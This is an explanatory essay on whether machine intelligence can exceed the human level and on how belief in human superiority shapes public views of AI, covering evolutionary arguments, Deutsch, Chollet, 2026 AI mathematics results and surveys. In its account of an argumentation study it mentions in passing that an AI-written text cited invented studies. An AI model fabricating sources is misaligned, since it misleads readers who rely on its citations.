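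The more abilities we compare, the less likely it is that one mind will beat another on all of them. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds would beat the other on everything would be 1 in 4 with three abilities, but only 1 in 512 with ten. The chance is higher if abilities tend to go together, as they do in people. This tendency, which psychologists summarize as a general factor, doesn't prove that there is a single scale, but it makes it more likely that two minds will rank in the same order under most reasonable ways of weighting the abilities.

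Humans don't outrank other animals on every ability. A bat is better at using echoes, and a squirrel may be better at remembering where it put things. If someone leaves out using echoes because it is a kind of hearing, not intelligence, then humans come first partly because of that omission. Some of Dunning's students chose their standards for a good therapist in a similar way.

Still, most lists of abilities that include language, mathematics and learning new skills will put humans above every other living animal, and only a strange weighting would put a bat first. Humans also lead by a wide margin on Macphail's standard, the range of problems that a species can solve. This is good support for the modest claim that humans are the most versatile problem-solvers evolution has produced on Earth so far. The stronger claim, that humans are evolution's highest product, also requires a judgement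 that versatility matters more than anything else a living thing can do, and that judgement cannot come from biology or intelligence tests.

The example also shows that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. Intelligence can have many dimensions, and a machine could still be more intelligent than any human by being better on all of them. The arithmetic doesn't show whether anyone can build such a machine. A machine could also matter a great deal without being better than us at everything. One that was far better than humans at science and strategy but very bad at folding laundry would have no agreed place in the ranking, yet most people would still worry about it.

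### Who is being anthropocentric?

People who expect superhuman AI and people who doubt it accuse each other of putting humans at the centre. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that on a scale of all possible minds, the two would be almost in the same place, with plenty of room above them. Kelly, one of the doubters, thinks that believers in superhuman AI treat human thinking as the standard kind, which machines will have more of, when it is one odd kind among a huge range of possible ones.

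The two accusations are compatible, because human intelligence could be an unusual mixture of abilities and also fall far short of what is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues believe roughly this. Like Kelly, they reject the idea that human intelligence is general, but they also think that AI can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and that imitating humans is "far too limited a goal".

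## Is human intelligence near a limit?

A machine could beat humans at everything only if intelligence can rise above the human level. The ceiling claim is that it can rise little or no further. Few people defend this claim outright, but Miles does in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, starting from John Maynard Smith's 1995 book on the major transitions in evolution. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he knew of nobody who had argued seriously and at length that machine intelligence would fizzle out. He thought this might be a selection effect, since people who expect nothing interesting to happen have little reason to write a paper about it.

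### The first species over the line

The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903, lasted 12 seconds. Engines had been improving gradually while inventors kept trying to take off, so the first success came when flight was barely possible.

Nick Bostrom reasoned about civilisation in a similar way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Yudkowsky holds much the same view. The argument has four steps:

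1. Our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually over millions of years.
2. A species needs some minimum of intelligence to start a technological civilisation.
3. By the standards of evolution, our ancestors started one soon after reaching that minimum.
4. Natural selection therefore had little time to carry them far beyond it, so the first builders of civilisation were close to the minimum.

Only a few hundred generations separate us from the people who founded the first civilisations, so if they had about the least intelligence needed to do so, then so do we. In that case, human intelligence could be near a limit only if this minimum were also close to the maximum possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

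In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky estimates that our species is about 100,000 years old, which is 4,000 generations of 25 years. Fossils from Morocco now suggest about 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations. Farming began about 480 generations ago and writing about 200.

But selection can do a great deal in 4,000 generations. The variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease took only about 140 to become common. For a trait like intelligence, geneticists estimate the gain per generation by multiplying the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences by the amount by which parents, weighted by their number of children, exceed the population's average. If the share is a half and parents exceed the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation, or 0.15 of an IQ point, the average rises by 0.005 standard deviations per generation. Over 4,000 generations, it rises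 by 20 standard deviations, or 300 IQ points.

Nobody thinks that happened. Selection for intelligence must have been even weaker than this, or the drawbacks of a better brain must have cancelled it. Skulls suggest that the drawbacks mattered, because human brains have not grown over the past 100,000 years and Neanderthals' were larger than ours. Yudkowsky himself concludes that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains in recent evolution. So lack of time is probably not why we aren't more intelligent. More likely, the benefits of extra intelligence stopped outweighing its drawbacks in an ape that lived by hunting and gathering.

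Another weakness of the comparison with the Wright brothers is that they were trying to fly, while nobody 50,000 years ago was trying to found a civilisation. Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within a few thousand years, after the last ice age ended and the climate became warmer and steadier. People had reached New Guinea some 50,000 years ago and lived largely cut off from other populations. It is unlikely that all these populations separately evolved the ability needed for farming at about the same time. Their common ancestors probably had it already, but lacked the right climate, dense populations and accumulated know-how.

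Know-how may also have shaped brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop in which useful skills favoured people who were better at learning from others, and better learners accumulated more skills. On this view, civilisation depended as much on a long build-up of culture as on individual intelligence. Humans may therefore have been clever enough for civilisation at least 1,500 generations before they built one, and could be some way above the minimum intelligence it requires.

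All this weakens the case that human intelligence is at the bottom of the range. It doesn't show that we are near the top, because a species can be well above the minimum and still far below the maximum.

### What holds brains back

Human intelligence evolved within the limits of an ape's body. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. A brain twice the size that used the same energy per gram would raise the body's needs by a fifth, or about 400 calories a day. A hunter-gatherer who needed that much more food might starve in a bad season, though someone with a supermarket nearby would hardly notice the difference.

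Birth is another constraint. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and its head already fits tightly in the birth canal. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, though he points out that babies with larger than average heads are often born safely. Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the timing of birth depends more on the energy a pregnant woman can supply than on her pelvis. Neither constraint limits intelligence in general, and a sperm whale's brain weighs nearly six times as much as ours.

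A heavier brain doesn't necessarily have more thinking power. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but its cerebral cortex has about a third as many neurons, roughly 5.6 billion compared with our 16 billion.

Brains are also slow. A neuron can fire around 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 sequential steps, although billions of neurons may be active at each step. Enlarging the brain doesn't raise this limit, and it makes signals travel further. Most of these limits are much looser for machines.

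| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | 100 megawatts in a large data centre, as much as 5 million brains |
| Size | A skull that fits through the birth canal at birth | A building or more |
| Steps in sequence per second | About 100 | Billions |
| Distance a signal covers in a thousandth of a second | About 10 cm | About 200 km in optical fibre |
| Passing on a skill | Months or years of teaching | Copying a file |

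Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in speed with a conversation. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, they would have exchanged about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could perform a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day.

Machines have limits too. They need chips, electricity and cooling, and present AI systems use far more energy than a brain. In a processor that takes three billion steps a second, light travels only 10 cm per step, so a computer the size of a building can't work as one very fast processor. Thinking faster also doesn't make up for a poor method. Yudkowsky remarks that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons, and he doesn't think people would become superintelligent just by thinking faster. Even a fast thinker may have to wait a week for a cell culture to grow.

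The brain's energy use is also evidence of how useful extra thinking was. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking had little value, the body would do better to use the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew as they improved, so for most of that history, extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefit may have levelled off more recently. That would reflect the value of intelligence to our ancestors, who needed food to fuel it, and would be very little evidence of what a machine could do with more intelligence.

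### How far apart are Einstein and the village idiot?

Yudkowsky complains that people put the village idiot at one end of the intelligence scale and Einstein at the other. He argues that we deal socially only with other humans, so the differences between them seem to span the whole scale. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he notes that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, suggests that they differ by a few small adjustments, and says he thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart.

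The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006. He thought Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The two may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky is comparing the brains' designs, and by that measure he is surely right. But a small change in design can make a huge difference to what a mind achieves. Einstein produced general relativity, which most people couldn't have done in any number of lifetimes, so measured by achievements in physics, the gap between him and most people is enormous.

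Another way to measure the range of human ability is by how long AI takes to cross it. In chess, this took about 30 years, from a program's first tournament win over an amateur in 1967 to the defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Progress in mathematics was much faster. AI systems still struggled with primary school word problems in 2021, and they now solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Time is a rough measure, because it also depends on how much money and effort people put in. Still, the results suggest that the range is wide in some subjects and narrow in others.

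The diagram's line also extends far to the right of Einstein, but drawing a line doesn't show that anything could exist there. Yudkowsky's examples, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, come from science fiction, and he admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. The known weaknesses of human thinking are better evidence that smarter minds are possible. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having trillions of connections between neurons. A mind could probably combine our strengths with reliable arithmetic and a memory that doesn't fade.

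A contributor to a discussion on Econlib, an economics site, argues that because intelligence varies with brain size among people, a brain with ten times as many neurons should be far beyond the human range. This extrapolates well past the differences seen between people. The correlation between brain size and measured intelligence is only about 0.3, and better childhood nutrition could be partly responsible for both. Yudkowsky points out that some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

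### Can humans already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to believe that intelligence has a ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that we can understand anything that any mind can understand.

Deutsch's view draws on a basic result in computer science. With enough time and memory, a very simple computer can run any program that any other computer allowed by known physics can run. Deutsch thinks that, similarly, once a species can invent and criticise explanations of any kind, no higher kind of mind is possible. Another mind could be faster or have a better memory, but people can make up for both with notebooks and computers. Hassabis's reply to LeCun, that brains could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, relies on much the same idea.

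Yudkowsky discusses a version of this argument from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which minds at the human level can think about anything thinkable. He replies by imagining someone who can't understand linear algebra, a branch of mathematics that most science students learn. With endless paper and patience, this person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, but would still not understand linear algebra. If one second of von Neumann's thought took 100 trillion steps, simulating it at one step a second would take about three million years. Yudkowsky adds that if being able to carry out such a simulation meant being able to think about anything, an immortal mouse would qualify too.

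This is a good objection to the view that being able to carry out a computation is the same as understanding it. Deutsch doesn't quite hold that view. He thinks people understand things by creating explanations, which a mouse can't do. He could also answer that people who fail at linear algebra were taught poorly or weren't interested, so their failure doesn't show that they couldn't have learned it.

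Even if Deutsch is right, the limit he describes is very high. If a machine could do in an afternoon what would take all of humanity a thousand years, and then explain the result to us, it would be consistent with his argument, but most people would call it far more intelligent than we are. His argument therefore supports the claim that nothing can be permanently beyond human understanding, but it doesn't rule out something much more intelligent than humans.

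We can't easily test his claim against our own experience. All the future technologies we can imagine seem understandable to humans, but we could hardly imagine one that wasn't.

### Intelligence outside the skull

In a 2017 essay called "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself more and more intelligent. Some of his arguments also bear on whether much higher intelligence would be useful at all.

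Chollet argued that a brain develops its abilities through a particular body, environment and culture. A child who grew up without human company would not become a scientist, however good her brain was. Most of what makes us capable is stored outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain wouldn't improve the civilisation it depends on. He also pointed out that people with extremely high IQs usually have ordinary careers, while many great scientists scored well below them. He thought that, past a certain point, circumstances limit what people achieve more than intelligence does.

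Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument four years earlier. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but much of that difference could come from our greater numbers and our ability to pass on knowledge. If so, learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain, and we shouldn't expect a more intelligent mind to have an equally large advantage over us.

He doubts that we have got most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. People share it slowly and lose much of it on the way, and printing brought huge further gains long after speech and writing. A machine could pass a skill to a thousand copies of itself without teaching any of them. He thinks that brains matter as well as culture. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer knowledge directly to one another.

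Chollet is right that a brain alone achieves little, but today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. His comparison of people with high and very high IQs also covers only brains of the same design and about the same size, so it's weak evidence about a mind that could read every paper in a field and remember them all.

### Slower is not the same as stopped

Chollet also argued that each scientific discovery is harder to make than the last, so science progresses at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. Economists have found good evidence that discoveries are getting harder. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

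Intelligence itself may become harder to improve in the same way. Whether this would produce a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first improvement. But if the second improvement is 1/2 the size of the first, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, the total grows very slowly but without limit. It passes 7 times the first improvement after a thousand steps and 14 times after a million.

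Nothing known about minds shows whether human intelligence is near a limit. Yudkowsky argues that the evolution of human brains shows no sign of sharply shrinking gains, and that there is no known reason why further gains should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. Fossils are weak evidence on the first point, because skulls preserve brain size but not ability. His second point is stronger. Gains might become much harder at some level, but if that level were exactly ours, we would need an explanation.

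Some problems get harder so fast that intelligence hardly helps. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raise this objection in their standard textbook on AI, according to an encyclopaedia article on *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster than ours could handle only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Such limits apply to every mind and could make a superintelligence less powerful than people imagine, but they don't suggest that humans have reached them. A slightly worse answer often takes far less work, and a better method for finding one can help more than a much faster machine.

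### Past the best mathematicians

Until recently, arguments about whether human intelligence is near a limit had to rely on analogies and chess programs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and prove special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing power that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers.

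One of the papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which would show that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as possible. It implies that the error in a formula for estimating how many primes there are below a number *x* is never much more than the square root of *x*. The October paper proved a weaker limit of roughly *x* to the power of 7/8, which was already far beyond anything known. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models.

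A few famous cases could mislead, so a count is more useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. People worked with AI on some of these, as Alpöge did, so not all 32 show what a machine can do alone.

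Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying huge numbers of cases, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, found that OpenAI's model had used a favourite technique of his on two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". His account also supports part of Chollet's case, because the model built on a technique that people had developed.

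These results refute the claim that no machine can do better than the best humans in a field that demands creativity. A machine doesn't have to be better at every problem to refute that claim. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but no mathematician has ever solved more than 200 open problems across so many fields.

Mathematics, however, suits machines unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. More than two-fifths of OpenAI's results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Chollet's point about the environment applies much less to mathematics than to medicine or business, where a thinker has to deal with patients, customers and slow experiments.

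Results on ordinary work are lower. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Human parity would be a little over 50%, since two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other on slightly more than half of the projects. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so the gap is closing quickly. But a system that helps to solve some of the hardest problems in physics and mathematics still does worse than a professional freelancer on most of these projects.

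The claim that no single system will surpass humans at everything is still open, though it looks weaker than it did a year ago. The claim that natural selection will never produce an animal more intelligent than humans is also still open, because AI systems did not arise by natural selection. There may be a limit somewhere above human intelligence, since any machine has only so much energy and time.

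Deutsch's ceiling has also not been disproved so far. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, writes in his post *The Mathocalypse* that he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases could do new things with them. If people do come to understand those ideas, the machines will have found the answers first, but they will have found nothing we can't understand. A proof that a computer could check, but that no mathematician could follow even after years of study and patient explanation, would be much harder for Deutsch to explain.

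## How does belief in human superiority affect what people think of AI?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing said people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the question, because "we like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior". He thought its supporters needed consolation more than refutation.

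The objection is a bad argument, because something can be both dreadful and possible. It is more plausible as a guess about psychology. Turing thought intellectuals would feel it most strongly, because they value thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

Someone can consider humans superior without doubting that machines could surpass them, because only the belief that human intelligence is the highest possible rules that out. Many people in 1950 also doubted machines for the simpler reason that a computer filled a room and did little except arithmetic.

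### Does chess still count?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Chess is the usual example. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. When IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people decided that chess had never required much intelligence.

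People who discounted chess as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue won may have been bad losers, but they also had new evidence. In 1958, everyone who played like a grandmaster could also hold a conversation and learn to cook, so skill at chess was good evidence of broader intelligence. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess. Its victory showed that a system can play superb chess without any of the other abilities that human players have. Skill at chess is still some evidence of intelligence in a person, so it isn't necessarily unfair to judge people and machines differently on this point.

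Redefinition looks more like bias when the only new information is that a machine has succeeded. Suppose a mathematician said in 2020 that proving a famous conjecture takes creativity, but now that an AI system has proved it, she says it only takes searching. If she has studied the system's method and can show that it searched, she has learned something about mathematics. If she hasn't, and still calls people who prove such things creative, she is probably protecting a belief she already held. One way to do this is to dismiss a success because the method isn't human, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism".

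One safeguard is to choose the test before anyone knows the result. Turing did this by replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In it, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But once chatbots could fool judges, some people concluded that the game had only ever tested imitation, and they may have been right.

### Articles about AI and articles about trees

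The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether reading about AI changes people's idea of what makes us human, in five studies with 5,111 participants. First they sorted human traits into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think only humans have, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the next study, some participants read an article about advances in AI and others read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait is to being human.

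Participants who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that only humans seemed to have. Santoro and Monin called this the AI Effect, a name computer scientists had already used for the complaint about chess. In their last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin add that participants did not rate the shared traits, such as logic and language, as any less essential, but gave more weight to traits that machines seemed to lack. If people stopped considering an ability essential whenever machines acquired it, as AI researchers complain, the ratings for logic and language should have fallen.

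The AI Effect could come from wounded pride, but it could also come from simply comparing humans with AI. Someone who has just looked at photographs of gorillas is more likely to mention bare skin when describing humans, without feeling threatened by gorillas. People may also consider a trait essential to being human without considering it superior, as they could with jealousy. And the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became well known. Someone who now jokes with a chatbot every day might no longer think humour is unique to humans.

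*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments with 920 people and concludes that abilities shared with machines do lose importance. In the first experiment, which used a Chinese survey platform, 80 people read that systems such as ChatGPT had a remarkable capacity to think and act. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

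The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. But this scale compares humans with robots, so a person who learns that robots plan well has a good reason to move towards the robot end, even if she thinks planning matters to humans just as much as before. Santoro and Monin's participants rated how essential each trait was to humans alone, and the drop didn't appear in those ratings.

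The researchers explain their result by "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that whatever sets one's group apart is disappearing. In the second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots scored 5.10 out of 7 on this threat, compared with 4.09 for those who read about limited ones. This difference accounted for part of the change in ratings. In the third experiment, the researchers manipulated the threat directly, which affected the ratings. However, one of the three questions they used to measure the threat was whether robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. Someone who likes robots could agree with that and be pleased about it, so the questions may have measured a belief about machines more than a fear of them.

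### A robot that dances

Machines can also change how people think of one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). People who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They also showed more support for treating human workers harshly, such as by replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their support averaged 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 among people who saw the parkour.

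Kim and McGill think that people include a humanlike robot in their idea of what humans are like. Because the robot seems to have less of a mind than a person, including it lowers their opinion of people. If so, a robot that is obviously unlike us should have the opposite effect, because people would contrast it with humans. In a second study, half of the 451 participants read that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants then rated humans in general on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean seeing people as less human.

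| | After the dancing video | After the parkour video |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Robot with superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

With an ordinary robot, the dancing video made people seem less human than the parkour video did. When the robot had superhuman vision, the reverse was true. This robot had superhuman eyesight, not superhuman intelligence, so the result doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would raise our opinion of one another. Because every group in the study saw a robot, the results also can't show whether the ordinary dancing robot lowered people's opinion of humans or the ordinary parkour robot raised it.

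To test whether people were reacting to a threat, Kim and McGill measured how much participants in the second study felt that the robot made humans less important. Taking this into account barely changed the result, which counts against wounded pride as the explanation for it.

### The same poem by a different author

The most direct evidence that a belief about humans affects judgements of AI comes from experiments on art. In 2023 Kobe Millet and colleagues reported four, in which 1,708 participants judged artworks that carried a human's name or an AI label. People liked the same work less, found it less creative and felt less awe when they thought an AI had made it. The bias was stronger among people who believed only humans can be creative.

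That is what we would expect if belief in human uniqueness made people rate AI lower. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who held them may have differed in other ways, such as knowing less about AI. Believing that only humans are creative is also narrower than believing that humans are superior.

Other researchers ran 16 online experiments with creative writing. In one, 1,342 Americans read a poem by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that ChatGPT had written it and told the rest that a poet had. Those who knew that the author was an AI rated the poem's quality and creativity lower and enjoyed it less. Telling people that the author was an AI also reduced all three ratings in an experiment with 2,753 people, but in another, with 2,755, it reduced enjoyment and had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity.

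In the last of these experiments, the effect of the label disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much effort readers thought the writing had taken, or how authentic they found it. These judgments may explain why the label mattered. People may value a hand-knitted jumper more than an identical factory-made one without thinking that knitters are superior to machines. Similarly, a reader who cares about effort, or wants to know what another person felt, has a reason to prefer a human poet even if the poems are equally good.

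A good argument is good whoever wrote it, so arguments should be easier to judge without considering the author. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave readers two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. About nine in ten readers could tell which was which. Among 49 readers with no special instruction, the human text averaged 4.20 and the AI text 3.56. Among 80 who first had a lesson in logical reasoning, the scores were closer, at 3.78 and 3.46.

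Readers tended to praise everything about the text they preferred and criticise everything about the other. Their general opinion of AI writing usually matched their scores. Some readers who liked the AI text praised the studies it cited, even though the AI had invented them, so bias can also favour AI.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap was bias, because it used a single pair of texts and the human one may have been better. In the first part of the study, readers also gave their opinion of AI writing after scoring the texts. A reader who had just seen a weak argument by an AI might reasonably say that AI argues badly.

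### From beliefs about humans to forecasts for AI

Santoro and Monin, Kim and McGill, and the researchers who measured distinctiveness threat all told people about machines and then measured how they thought about humans. To find out whether belief in human superiority affects what people think of AI, researchers have to start with that belief and then measure attitudes toward AI. Millet's team did this for art, but the experiments described so far don't show whether people who rank humans highest expect less of AI, trust it less or worry about it less.

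*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (2026) measured how much people felt AI threatened human uniqueness and compared this with their willingness to work with humanlike AI. The researchers note that because they measured the threat after asking about willingness, they can describe a correlation but can't show that feeling threatened affected willingness. Feeling that AI threatens human uniqueness is also different from believing that humans are superior.

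The evidence is better on what happens when people's expectations of AI change. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) describes a pilot study with 331 people in the United Kingdom. Half read that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human. The others read that AI could never become smart in the way we are. Participants then rated how intelligent near-future AI would be compared with a human, from −3 (much less) to 3 (much more). The average was 1.78 in the first group and −0.78 in the second.

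Those who expected AI to be more intelligent also expected it to be more dangerous (5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.05). Yet they considered it slightly more trustworthy and moral, though still less moral than an average person. In another pilot study, 374 people read about a fictional system, OmegaAI, that had either identified a promising vaccine or failed to. Those who read that it had succeeded thought it was more intelligent but, if anything, a little less dangerous. So people don't always find a more intelligent AI more threatening, especially when it has identified a promising vaccine.

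If believing that nothing can be more intelligent than humans lowers people's expectations of AI, it could make them worry less about AI in general but also trust it less. Nothing here tests whether the belief does lower expectations. A better study would ask people whether anything could be more intelligent than humans, then ask them when they expect AI to do particular tasks better than any person. It would also need to measure religion, politics and knowledge of AI, which could influence both answers.

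The same study could cover moral concern for AI. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, many people put humans before aliens from an equally intelligent species. Someone who expects AI to become more intelligent than us may therefore still think its interests matter less than ours, although the experiments didn't include machines.

### Do people expect AI to surpass them?

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). This is strong evidence that many people can't, or don't, imagine a machine more intelligent than themselves. Their view is close to the claim that human intelligence is a ceiling, at least for machines.

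But 64% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would become able to do any intellectual task a human can. The two figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents gave both answers. They may have expected AI to match humans and then stop improving, which would be a very clear example of the ceiling claim. More likely, many of them found each statement plausible when they read it and didn't compare the two.

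People express less confidence in humans when asked other questions. In July 2026, 33% of Americans told YouGov that AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. They rated AI more favorably on factual knowledge (44% better, 18% worse) than on creativity (25% better, 37% worse). Of the 14 people on YouGov's list, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more respondents rated above AI than below it.

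Respondents also compared AI's thinking with their own, and more rated AI's as better than rated it as worse. This is surprising, given how readily people rate themselves above average. Perhaps people protect their self-regard less when the rival is a machine. Or they may already see a computer's thinking as different in kind from theirs, so losing to it hurts their pride no more than losing a race to a car.

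The idea isn't new to the public either. In an older YouGov poll in Britain, 21% of people said robots had already overtaken human intelligence, 38% expected them to in time, and only 20% doubted they ever would.

People seem less able to imagine how quickly AI might improve. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, both now and in ten years. These are the shares who said AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than people.

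| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Across all 22 tasks, respondents expected an average rise of only four percentage points over ten years. This resembles the end of history illusion, in which people remember having changed a lot but expect to change little. The forecast is surprisingly small for a technology that went from primary school word problems to famous open problems in about five years. Some respondents may have had particular limits in mind, such as a view that no machine could ever make a proper ethical decision, but that can't easily explain the answers about translation or software.

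In the same survey, 61% said that AI would affect society a lot, so the forecasts do not come from a belief that AI is unimportant. People can expect a technology, such as a new drug or weapon, to have enormous effects without expecting it to become much more capable.

### Worrying about survival

According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival: 38% are very concerned and 35% are somewhat concerned. This makes it hard to argue that Americans in general think humans are too superior for a machine to endanger.

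It is weaker evidence that they expect something more intelligent than themselves. A virus could threaten human survival without being intelligent, and an AI system of modest ability could do so by helping a terrorist build a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People can also be "somewhat concerned" about something they consider very unlikely, just as they insure their houses against fire.

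Political identity also affects the answers. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals are more likely to have responded to news, or to the politics of the AI industry, than to have changed their minds about the rank of the human species in three years.

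The wording of survey questions also affects how people answer. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys that asked different questions. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, though many chose a middle answer when they could. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% gave a middle answer.

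### Errors, companies and jobs

People who view AI negatively may doubt its abilities or dislike its effects. Belief in human superiority would mainly explain doubts about its abilities, since someone who fears AI will take his job has usually accepted that it could do the work.

Many Americans fear that AI will take jobs, which suggests that they consider it capable. In March 2026, 70% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. A Bentley University and Gallup poll, reported by Semafor, put the figure at nearly eight in ten. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about jobs, and wanted to slow its development without stopping it.

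Most people also distrust those who build and sell AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Bentley-Gallup poll, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. This distrust could make people doubt AI's abilities, because companies have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do. People who doubt AI for this reason may have no view on whether humans are superior.

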